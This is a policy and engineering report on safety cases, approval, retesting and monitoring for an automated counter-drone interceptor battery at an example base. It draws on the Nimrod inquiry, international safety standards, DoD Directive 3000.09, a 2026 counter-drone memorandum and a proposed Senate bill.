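*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems handed over the safety case without disclosing that it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Among these was the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft,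 and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.

The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed to the people involved, who widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so earlier flights gave no evidence about fuel overflowing from it. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. The owners of a missile battery could similarly rely too much on its long record without incident after changing its software or moving it to a busier base.

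In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. The most serious is that their writers set out to argue that the equipment is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the safety cases become "self-fulfilling prophesies". Large diagrams can make this worse, because a reader impressed by several yards of connected boxes may not check whether the logic holds. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods had helped write their safety case, and few knew it existed.

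Similar complaints had come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster, several years before the Nimrod was lost. One witness said that safety auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them inside the ministry and giving operators a major role. According to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), *Nimrod Review*, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry's 2023 standard nevertheless keeps the old name and a definition almost identical to the one he wanted to replace. Contractors still write safety cases under the standard, although the units that use the equipment may write their own.

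### Doubts, challengers and indicators

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. One remedy for a case that only argues for safety is to record reasons each claim might be false, which some engineers call defeaters. A defeater for the third sub-claim at the example base would be that two tracks may swap labels and give both the supervisor and the inhibit wrong information. The engineers could then forbid automatic fire when two tracks cross.

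Each open doubt at the base needs a named owner and a practical consequence, such as launchers that stay locked until someone resolves it. Writing the doubt down is not enough. The Nimrod's fatal hazard was on the list, but people with the authority to act on it left it open and then called it tolerable.

Independent reviewers can also fail, as QinetiQ did when it approved reports it had not read. Under the Ministry of Defence's standard, the ministry, rather than the contractor, appoints the independent safety auditor, but the standard does not require a project to have one. A sceptical reviewer could write an opposing case, setting out the best argument that the battery will shoot down an airliner. The ministry could also test the reviewers by planting an error in the safety case, such as test tracks that also appear in the training data, and seeing whether they find it.

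A safety case that is correct when officials sign it can be wrong a year later. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this by attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim it is attached to no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

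The base should choose indicators that change quickly. Suppose a new flying school opens nearby and false declarations rise from ten a year to 30. In four months the base would record about ten of them instead of three or four. If the true rate were still ten a year, a count that high would occur in about one four-month period in 400. Over the same four months, there would still be a 90% chance of no unintended engagement. Waiting for an accident to show that the first sub-claim had failed would therefore take longer and could kill people.

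### Assurance cases for military AI

The US Department of Defense is considering similar methods. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the department's chief AI office, propose a three-phase process for military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The phases are preparing the claims, gathering evidence until the right people accept the case, and maintaining the case in service. The top-level claim is that a system achieves its intended outcomes and avoids unacceptable risks.

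They also want one case to cover safety, security, law and performance, because specialists who work separately can miss problems that involve more than one field. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts and security testers its software, without either noticing that an altered image can make the robot move dangerously. The process requires reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

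The framework counts a system as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the top-level claim and accept the case for it. This is a weakness, because the people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case were confident too. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance itself more strictly, as the *grounds* for confidence, so much depends on who judges those grounds. They leave each programme to decide who does so and what level of risk is acceptable.

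In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) treat the acceptable level of risk as the central question. They argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" while dropping the thresholds that gave them meaning, and that elected governments, not technologists, should set those thresholds. Their main concern is foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, which differ greatly from a drone classifier. But their point about thresholds still applies, because a safety case for any weapon is meaningless if nobody has decided how much risk is too much.

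They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people. At two deaths per engagement, the base's target of one unintended engagement in ten years means 0.2 deaths a year. Spread evenly over 20,000 people who fly or live nearby, that is an annual risk of one in 100,000 for each person, a tenth of Starr's limit. But if half of the unintended engagements involved the same crop-sprayer, its pilot would face a risk of about one in 20 a year, 500 times the limit. A safety case for the base therefore needs a claim about the most exposed person as well as one about the total.

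The evidence deserves as much scrutiny as the threshold, and a reviewer could apply the four comparisons from Richard and colleagues to every row of the base's case. The third row would fail on its test points unless the artificial tracks reproduced the faults that occur in service.

### Harm when nothing is broken

A car's emergency brake can harm someone without malfunctioning, for example by misclassifying a shadow as a pedestrian and stopping the car in front of a lorry. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers these hazards, which come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. UL 4600 requires the safety case for an autonomous vehicle to cover them as well. The British defence standard similarly requires contractors to consider the unwanted effects of normal functions.

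ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The light aircraft with a dead radio is a known hazard at the example base, so engineers can change the rule or restrict the battery's use. Helicopters in sleet were an unknown hazard until somebody tested the system on them. Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards, but the unknown ones are harder to reduce because developers cannot count how many remain.

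A statistical rule known as Good–Turing estimation, which is not specific to the standard, gives a rough idea of how much remains unseen:

share of future tracks of a new kind ≈ kinds of situation seen exactly once / total tracks seen

If 30 kinds of situation each occurred once in the base's 10,000 tracks, about 0.3% of next year's tracks, or 30, would be of a kind new to the battery. If it fired at one in 100 of those, it would cause 0.3 unintended engagements a year, three times the target. The estimate assumes the traffic stays much the same, but an enemy can introduce new situations deliberately, and ISO 21448 leaves such attacks to security standards.

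### Rare demands and constant exposure

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems in industrial plant, separates equipment that waits for an emergency from equipment that works often or all the time. An emergency shut-off valve may wait for years, so what matters is the chance that it fails when needed. A controller that keeps a machine below a safe speed can cause harm at any moment, so engineers measure its dangerous failures per hour. The standard has four levels of increasing strictness for each:

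| Safety integrity level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always working: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 per million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per billion hours |

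Missed engagements should be measured by the chance of failing when needed, because each hostile drone is a separate demand on the battery. An hourly rate would be misleading, since a base that nobody attacks misses no drones even if its battery is broken. With the good supervisor and the automatic limit, the base misses 12 of 200 drones, or 6%, which falls within level 1. That assumes every interceptor hits; if one in ten missed, the figure would rise to about 15%, too high for any level.

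Unintended engagements are best measured per hour, because friendly aircraft are at risk whenever the battery is armed. Measuring them per hostile drone would make the battery look safer whenever the enemy sent more drones, even though the danger to an airliner had not changed. The target of one unintended engagement in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours, which is slightly too frequent even for level 1.

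The standard sets the boundary at one demand a year, so a base that faces ten drones a year would formally fall in the second column. The per-demand measure is still more informative about missed drones, because it separates how well the defence works from how often the enemy attacks.

Equipment that mostly waits can also be broken for months before anyone notices. For a hidden fault that occurs at a steady rate, the chance of finding the equipment out of order is approximately:

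chance of failing when needed ≈ faults per year × years between tests / 2

If a launcher develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, testing it once a year leaves a 5% chance that it will not work when a drone arrives. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. This calculation suits switches and motors but not a classifier that mislabels a new type of drone, since monthly tests with the old types would never reveal the problem.

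### Always and never

American nuclear-weapon engineers work to a rule known as "always/never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Under the Pentagon's 1968 Walske criteria, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each crash, fire or other accident.

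Trials could not show that a weapon meets the first limit, because they would need about 3 billion weapon lifetimes without a failure. Engineers rely on physical barriers instead. Modern designs electrically isolate the critical parts behind switches called strong links, which should connect those parts only in response to deliberate signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong links fail. Two barriers that each fail in one accident in 1,000 would together meet the one-in-a-million limit, but only if they fail independently.

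Earlier weapons had less protection. When a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, two hydrogen bombs fell from it. An engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

The base could keep a physical break in each launcher's firing circuit that closes only after a distinctive signal from outside the classifier's computer. This would protect against launches caused by a short circuit, a lightning strike or crashed software. It would not protect an airliner that the software had mislabelled and the supervisor had failed to recognise, because the order to fire would arrive with all the correct signals. The base therefore needs separate limits for accidental launches and mistaken ones. The limit on accidental launches can be far stricter, because a simple barrier can prevent them without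 blocking many correct shots.

The need for readiness also limits the comparison, because a nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades but the battery has to fire within seconds of an alert. Crews would probably close the break at the start of a raid, when friendly aircraft are also likely to be returning.

### What each idea would require at the base

| Idea | Origin | What it would require here | What does not carry over |
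|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checks on the parts that change slowly | Aviation software | Level A methods for the firing rule and the launcher lock | Code coverage as evidence that a classifier works |
| An argument that includes counter-evidence | British defence standard | A case for both kinds of error, with an owner for each open doubt | Confidence from a long service record after the software or traffic has changed |
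| Assurance of a learned component in stages | AMLAS | Separate data, independent testers and limits for each type of aircraft | The assumption that the system's own requirements are correct |
| One claim for effectiveness and risk | Kapusta and colleagues | A limit on missed drones beside the limit on unintended engagements | Acceptance by stakeholders as sufficient proof |
| Harm without a fault | ISO 21448 | A search for harmless aircraft that fit the rule for hostile ones | Road users who do not try to deceive the system |
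| Indicators attached to claims | UL 4600 | Counts of false declarations, with a response agreed in advance | Stopping as a usually safe response |
| Different measures for rare and constant risks | IEC 61508 | Missed drones per attack; unintended engagements per hour | Formulas for random faults, when the cause is a wrong label |
| "Always/never" and physical barriers | Nuclear weapons | A break in the firing circuit that the classifier cannot close | Decades in a locked state; protection against a wrong target |

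## The decision to field, and testing again after every change

Once the example base has a safety case, officials must decide whether the battery may go into service. They approve one version of the software for one set of conditions, but the software and the conditions will both change. American policy describes the first approval in detail but is much less specific about updates. The Pentagon's 2026 orders on counter-drone weapons call for some approvals within days or weeks.

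### Two approvals, three signatures each

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must both agree, as must the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. These are the main things the officials must verify:

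| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects nearby | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
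| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

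None of these items contains a number. The directive requires research officials to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set any.

The 2012 edition of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated, while the 2023 edition requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more realistic, since trials cannot rule out a rare failure, but an official now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. At the example base, the official could accept seven years of traffic, which gives 50% confidence, or require 30 years, which gives 95%. The Pentagon's chief technology officer agrees that the directive needs updating, but the 2023 text applies until the department replaces it.

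In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver covers the two approvals. The rules on testing are in a different section, so a waiver doesn't cancel the tests, although it removes the officials' check of the results. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

### Why the example base would skip the senior review

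The base's battery would probably never need a waiver, because the directive exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. To be exempt, a weapon must be supervised by an operator, target equipment rather than people, and provide local defence against attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. The exemption covers the defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people on them, and of deployed uncrewed vehicles. A battery can be exempt even if it is some distance from the base it protects.

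This exemption has a reasonable basis, since such weapons have a long service record and shooting down a drone kills no crew. But it covers fast or massed attacks, when supervision is weakest. The battery avoids an outside review partly because it has a supervisor, who may be unable to supervise it during those attacks.

Weapons exempt from senior approval must still be tested. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the programme uses. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try to break in through the weapon's networks. The service must also obtain a legal review and certify its operators' training. If commanders want to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover, for example against people, they need senior approval.

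An exempt weapon does not go through review by three senior officials outside the service that wants it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes and any others under that office's oversight, but a cheap interceptor battery may fall into neither group. The service would then decide for itself whether its evidence was sufficient.

### Britain's policy and the legal review

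British policy starts from the technology. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to the department's use of AI in general and makes senior officers in each part of defence answerable for it. It would cover a learned drone classifier that only advised an operator, which would not have to go to senior officials under Directive 3000.09. An automatic gun that runs on handwritten rules is plainly an autonomous weapon under the American directive but fits less obviously under a policy about AI. For a battery with both kinds of software, the British approach brings the learned software, which is the least predictable part, under scrutiny, while the American one concentrates on who decides to fire.

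Both countries also carry out legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications of autonomous weapons. Article 36 refers only to a "new" weapon, so lawyers can disagree about whether retrained software counts.

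A lawyer reviewing a rifle mostly doesn't need to assess how targets are chosen, because the soldier chooses them. At the example base, software makes part of that choice, so the lawyer needs to know how often it mislabels each kind of aircraft and in what conditions. The protocol doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require states to publish their reviews. A state can therefore approve a weapon as lawful without anyone outside its government knowing how often the weapon misidentifies targets.

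States have discussed new international rules on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's seventh review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and limiting the targets, duration and area of use of the rest. Under that proposal, the example base's battery would face these limits, and its owners would have to show that its classifier was predictable enough to avoid the ban.

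### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that its targets include slow radio-frequency approvals and arduous safety reviews. The main provisions appear in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* and in a department announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer:

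- **Reuse.** Officials must use earlier approvals, test results and safeguards to speed up comparable decisions. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- **Conditional approval.** If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer-term paperwork continues.
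- **Deadlines.** Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.
- **Refusals.** An official who turns down a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

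A "corrected copy" of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. According to a footnote, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's new uncrewed-systems office. The new copy also omits a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Finished legal reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

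### The case for speed

There is good evidence that slow decisions have left bases exposed. The DoD Inspector General (2026) visited ten sites where drones had intruded and called for immediate attention to protecting those sites. Air University's *Joint interagency task force marks 6 months with accelerated delivery* quotes the inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations open to the threat.

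Some delays also add nothing to safety. According to Kommersant's *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*, a Russian newspaper report, Hegseth complains in the memorandum that approvals get stuck in slow, disconnected, sequential processes. Four three-month reviews take a year in sequence but three months in parallel, and officials get the same evidence either way. A service learns little by repeating another service's review of an identical weapon. Many counter-drone systems are not weapons. A passive sensor that detects a drone's radio signals can't shoot down an airliner, and the memorandum spares such equipment an extensive legal review.

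Delaying fielding can also lead to deaths. With the good supervisor and the automatic limit, the battery at the example base stops 188 of 200 drones in 20 years, or 9.4 a year. If each drone stopped would have killed one person, fielding the battery six months late would lead to 4.7 deaths on average. Suppose a six-month review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause five unintended engagements, each killing two people, before anyone corrected it. The review would save one life on average. It would need a 47% chance of finding the fault to justify the delay.

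This argument is strong at a base under attack but much weaker where most intruding drones carry cameras. If only one hostile drone in 100 would kill somebody, the six-month delay leads to 0.047 deaths, and a review with a 0.5% chance of finding the fault is worth the wait. At that level of threat, the battery shouldn't fire automatically if saving lives is the only purpose, because it would prevent about 0.09 deaths a year and cause 0.2 even if it met its safety target. Commanders would have to justify automatic fire by the secrets or aircraft it protected.

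According to the memorandum's announcement, the policy does not authorise compromises to public safety or change the rules for using counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reports a separate November agreement between federal agencies on the same theme. These assurances matter, but reviewers will also respond to incentives. Suppose a safety engineer discovers on day 29 that the test tracks for a new classifier overlap with its training data. Refusing approval means signing an explanation and reporting a "risk of inaction" to a task force whose job is to remove delays, while a conditional approval requires neither.

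Requiring a signature for a refusal is fair, because MIL-STD-882E already requires one for accepting a risk. It would be fairer if the task force also counted the approvals that later proved mistaken. Otherwise its records will show how often caution delayed a weapon but not how often caution was justified.

The condition for interim approval, that the risk be "manageable", is also unclear, because MIL-STD-882E has no risk level by that name. If the word covered any risk that a supervisor is supposed to control, almost every battery would qualify. A stricter reading would limit interim approval to risks that testers have measured and that a specific safeguard controls.

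The ten-day limit on legal review starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so it is less worrying than it looks. If they can insist on error rates for each kind of aircraft before they start, the deadline should do little harm. If a maker's brochure counts as enough, they will be reviewing a description of the weapon without evidence of how it behaves.

### When evidence from one base holds at another

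According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum's rule on reuse applies to commanders facing the same threat. That is a sensible condition for reusing evidence about missed drones, but false declarations depend mainly on harmless traffic. Two bases may face the same model of drone but have different harmless traffic nearby, for example if one is beside an international airport and the other beside a flying school.

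Testers can still reuse much of the evidence if they break it down by type of aircraft:

expected false declarations = total, over all types, of (tracks of that type × share of them mislabelled)

The next table applies this to the example base and to a second base with the same software and number of tracks. The shares and error rates are invented.

| Type of track | Share mislabelled | Share of traffic at the example base | Share of traffic at the second base |
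|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners and other large aircraft | 0.01% | 60% | 20% |
| Light aircraft | 0.3% | 20% | 60% |
| Birds and hobby drones | 0.17% | 20% | 20% |
| All harmless tracks | | 0.1% mislabelled, 10 a year | 0.22% mislabelled, 22 a year |

With identical software, the second base would have more than twice as many false declarations as the first. It could find this out without repeating every test, because counting local traffic for a few weeks would give the last column. Supporters of reuse are therefore right that most of the original work is still valuable, but a copy of the first base's approval would understate the number of false declarations by more than half.

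The estimate for the second base also depends more heavily on the least certain figure in the table. The first base's 0.3% error rate for light aircraft comes from six errors in 2,000 tracks. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would give the second base about 35 false declarations a year from light aircraft alone. If the second base's traffic includes helicopters in sleet, which never appear at the first base, testers have to measure the error rate for them.

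Other evidence transfers less easily. How many errors a supervisor catches depends on the crew's training, their other duties and whether they have a telephone line to the control tower. A no-fire sector has no effect until someone draws it on the local map. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, Ross describes defending the United States and supporting troops abroad as tasks of the same organisation, but evidence from a war zone is especially hard to use at home. An interceptor with a good record over a front line, where few civilian aircraft fly, has hardly been tested for the error that matters most near an American town, which is hitting a civilian aircraft.

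The task force has made comparison easier by adopting standard testing guidelines in March 2026, and it will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safeguards. An independent check on how the services follow its guidance would also help. The Pentagon's inspector general announced one that April, covering testing, purchasing and use. In June the office changed the check's objective and renamed it the Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026).

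### What Congress might require

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, want to put the review of autonomous weapons into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it department policy to use autonomy as much as practicable under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It would require the first review before prototyping, earlier than the directive does. One under secretary would carry out both reviews and would consult the Vice Chairman before fielding, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree.

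Each verification would last three years, after which the weapon would need another. This is stricter than the directive, which sets no expiry date. But the bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified. With two software updates a year, the example base would install about six versions in three years. Each could be substantially similar to the one before, yet the sixth could differ greatly from the version that officials reviewed. The bill doesn't define how similar a variant must be. Comparing every new version with the one that officials reviewed, not just with its predecessor, would prevent this drift.

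The bill also exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept urgent or saturation attacks on equipment targets. Its exemption is broader than the directive's because it doesn't mention local defence or require people at the site. The bill's testing duties apply only to systems covered by its general policy, and the exemption removes these weapons from that policy. As drafted, the bill would therefore not require tests of the battery at the example base, a result its sponsors may not have intended. Directive 3000.09 would still require them, but the department can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

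Future uses of a weapon that nobody monitors continuously could also be exempt from the bill's reviews if the Secretary reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. The exemption is reasonable given how often supervisors fail, but 30 days is very little time for a committee to judge a statistical comparison.

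The bill would make reviews expire, which addresses part of Senator Joni Ernst's complaint that the directive wasn't designed for the current pace of change. Proposals like this often become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, and Congress had not passed the 2027 act by the summer.

### Which tests an update reopens

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate new testing after any change to a weapon that has completed its initial operational tests, to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive may require more testing if the change adds or revises an operating state, such as a mode in which the battery keeps firing when its link to the operator fails. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states, could require a new operational test of the whole system. Such a change might, for example, let the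 battery go from tracking straight to automatic fire without the operator switching it.

A retrained classifier may change neither. The battery has the same modes and switches between them in the same way, but it may now label a crop-sprayer hostile. Programme managers who looked only for new states could mistake retraining for routine maintenance. The base needs its own rule that links each kind of change to the evidence it could invalidate:

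| Change | Evidence it could invalidate | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | Supervisor's catch rate and decision time | Artificial tracks during ordinary watches |
| Retrained classifier | Error rates, and how well the other barriers catch its errors | Withheld data, recorded traffic, shadow operation and tests of both barriers |
| New firing rule or lock software | Proof that a locked battery cannot fire | Level A checks and fault tests |
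| New camera or radar | Almost everything based on the old sensor's data | Component tests onwards, with new recordings |
| New interceptor | Flight time, abort margin and spread of wreckage | Range firings and new no-fire margins |
| New flying school nearby, same battery | The assumed mix of traffic | A traffic count and local shadow operation |

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to check whether an update has broken anything. For a classifier, the most useful result is often the list of tracks on which the old and new versions disagree, because two versions can have the same average error rate but misclassify different aircraft.

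The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogramme the algorithms with new data. This is a safety requirement as well as a military one, since a battery that mislabels air ambulances needs correcting quickly. But quick retraining helps only if the tests can be repeated just as quickly. Automatic replay allows this for most of the classifier's tests, but not for the crew's.

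### A retrained classifier at the example base

Suppose a new type of drone accounts for four of the ten that attack the base each year. The current classifier recognises only 60% of them, so it misses 1.6 a year. A retrained version recognises 95% and misses 0.2. Its recognition of the older types falls from 99% to 98%, so it misses about 0.06 more of those a year. The commander has good reason to want the new version immediately.

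Engineers replay 50,000 harmless tracks the base has recorded over five years. At ten tracks a second, the replay takes under an hour and a half. The old version makes 50 false declarations and the new one makes 45, which looks like a small improvement on harmless traffic too.

The new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors but makes 25 new ones. If the versions were equally good and the errors independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 59% of the time, so the replay doesn't show that the new version is better. More importantly, 20 of the 25 new errors involve helicopters flying to the local hospital. These helicopters apparently share a feature with the new drone when seen from some angles.

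The base's safety case assumed that the supervisor and the inhibit each stop nine in ten of the errors that reach them. Testers measured those rates on the old version's errors. Suppose the inhibit relies on the civil air-traffic radar, which loses half of the hospital helicopters as they descend behind buildings. If the supervisor still catches 90%, the yearly figures are:

| | False declarations | Missed by supervisor | Missed by inhibit too | Unintended engagements |
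|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, all errors | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| New version, hospital helicopters | 4 | 10% | 50% | 0.20 |
| New version, other errors | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |

The new version makes fewer false declarations but would cause 0.25 unintended engagements a year, two and a half times the target. Anyone who approved it based on its average error rate would have missed this.

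A good remedy is a no-fire sector over the hospital's approach route, where only an operator who has checked with the hospital can release a shot. If it stops every automatic shot at the helicopters, the base would have 0.05 unintended engagements a year, half its target, and keep nearly all of the improvement against the new drone. This is better than firing automatically only when both versions label a track hostile, which would cut the false declarations to the 20 in five years that both versions make, but would also make the battery miss at least 40% of the new drones again.

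The memorandum's conditional approvals could work well here. Officials could approve the new version for 90 days, with the no-fire sector switched on, while engineers collect more recordings of helicopters and retrain it. The officials should state what evidence would extend the approval, and the battery should return to a more restricted mode if the 90 days end without that evidence.

### Releasing it in stages

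Replay can't reproduce aircraft that arrived after the recordings ended, so the new version still needs testing on live traffic before it controls a launcher.

| Stage | What decides to fire | Main purpose | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Nothing | Find new errors on recorded traffic | A new kind of error with no safeguard |
| 2. Shadow operation | The old version, supervised | Try the new version on live traffic | More false declarations than replay predicted |
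| 3. Recommendations only | The operator | Measure how crews handle the new errors | Catch rate below nine in ten |
| 4. Automatic fire at a few bases | The new version, supervised | Find problems in full use | Any indicator over its limit |
| 5. Automatic fire at all suitable bases | The new version, supervised | Normal service | The same |

One base records only about 830 tracks a month, in which the new version would probably make one false declaration or none. Fifty bases would record about 42,000, and the expected number of false declarations would be 37. A count of 60 would be very hard to explain by chance. Data from all fifty would also reveal local problems that the example base doesn't have, just as the other 49 might not have a hospital nearby, as it does.

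Crews can practise with the new version in the third stage, when it recommends but can't fire by itself. Testers should insert artificial hospital flights into ordinary watches, because the supervisor's 90% is still an assumption for these errors. Local crews may do better than 90% if they know the helicopter's route, while visiting crews may do worse.

During each stage, the old version stays in use and misses more of the new drones than its replacement would. At 1.4 extra misses a year, a two-month release means about 0.2 more missed drones, which is a small loss at a quiet base. If the drones arrived ten times as often, the same delay would mean more than two extra misses, and officials might reasonably shorten the shadow stage and accept tighter no-fire sectors in exchange.

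The base also needs a tested way to go back to the old version, because a changed map format or a new radar setting can break the old software. Going back is a safe response to a sudden rise in false declarations, but a poor one during an attack because it restores the old weakness against the new drone.

### Monitoring, and taking permission away

Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. The service that owns an autonomous weapon, even an exempt one, must watch for changes that call for more testing. At the example base, useful measurements would include false declarations per month, the mix of aircraft, vetoes and how long they took, shots that the inhibit blocked, and drones that the battery failed to recognise.

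Some of these trends are ambiguous on their own. A fall in vetoes may mean that the classifier has improved, or that the crew have stopped checking it. Somebody has to examine a sample of the tracks to find out which. A rise in blocked shots may mean that the inhibit is working but that the stages before it are failing more often. The crew might never notice the rise, because no aircraft is hit and nothing on the base seems to have gone wrong.

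Unlike a drifting indicator, an unintended engagement should lead the commander to stop automatic fire until investigators know the cause. Even one proves that some combination of conditions can defeat every barrier, and those conditions may return the next day. It doesn't prove that the battery exceeds the target rate, since at that rate there is a 9.5% chance of at least one in any year. If two occur in a year, officials should also doubt the safety case itself, because that would happen less than 0.5% of the time at the target rate.

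When automatic fire is stopped, the launchers can stay unlocked and the battery can go back to recommending shots. This makes little difference on an ordinary day, but in a large raid some drones would probably get through. The launchers should lock if the fault also affects the operator's information, or if a test shows that the lock or the veto no longer works, because an operator needs reliable data and a working switch to act as a safeguard.

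Officials should agree on the reasons for withdrawal before the battery enters service, when nobody is under attack or defending a decision already made. A duty officer should be able to withdraw permission for automatic fire at once, but restoring it should require an explanation of the fault, new test results and the signature of someone outside the crew. Under the memorandum, the pause might well be reported to the task force as a "risk of inaction", and the duty officer needs to know beforehand that reporting it will not count as a failure to act.
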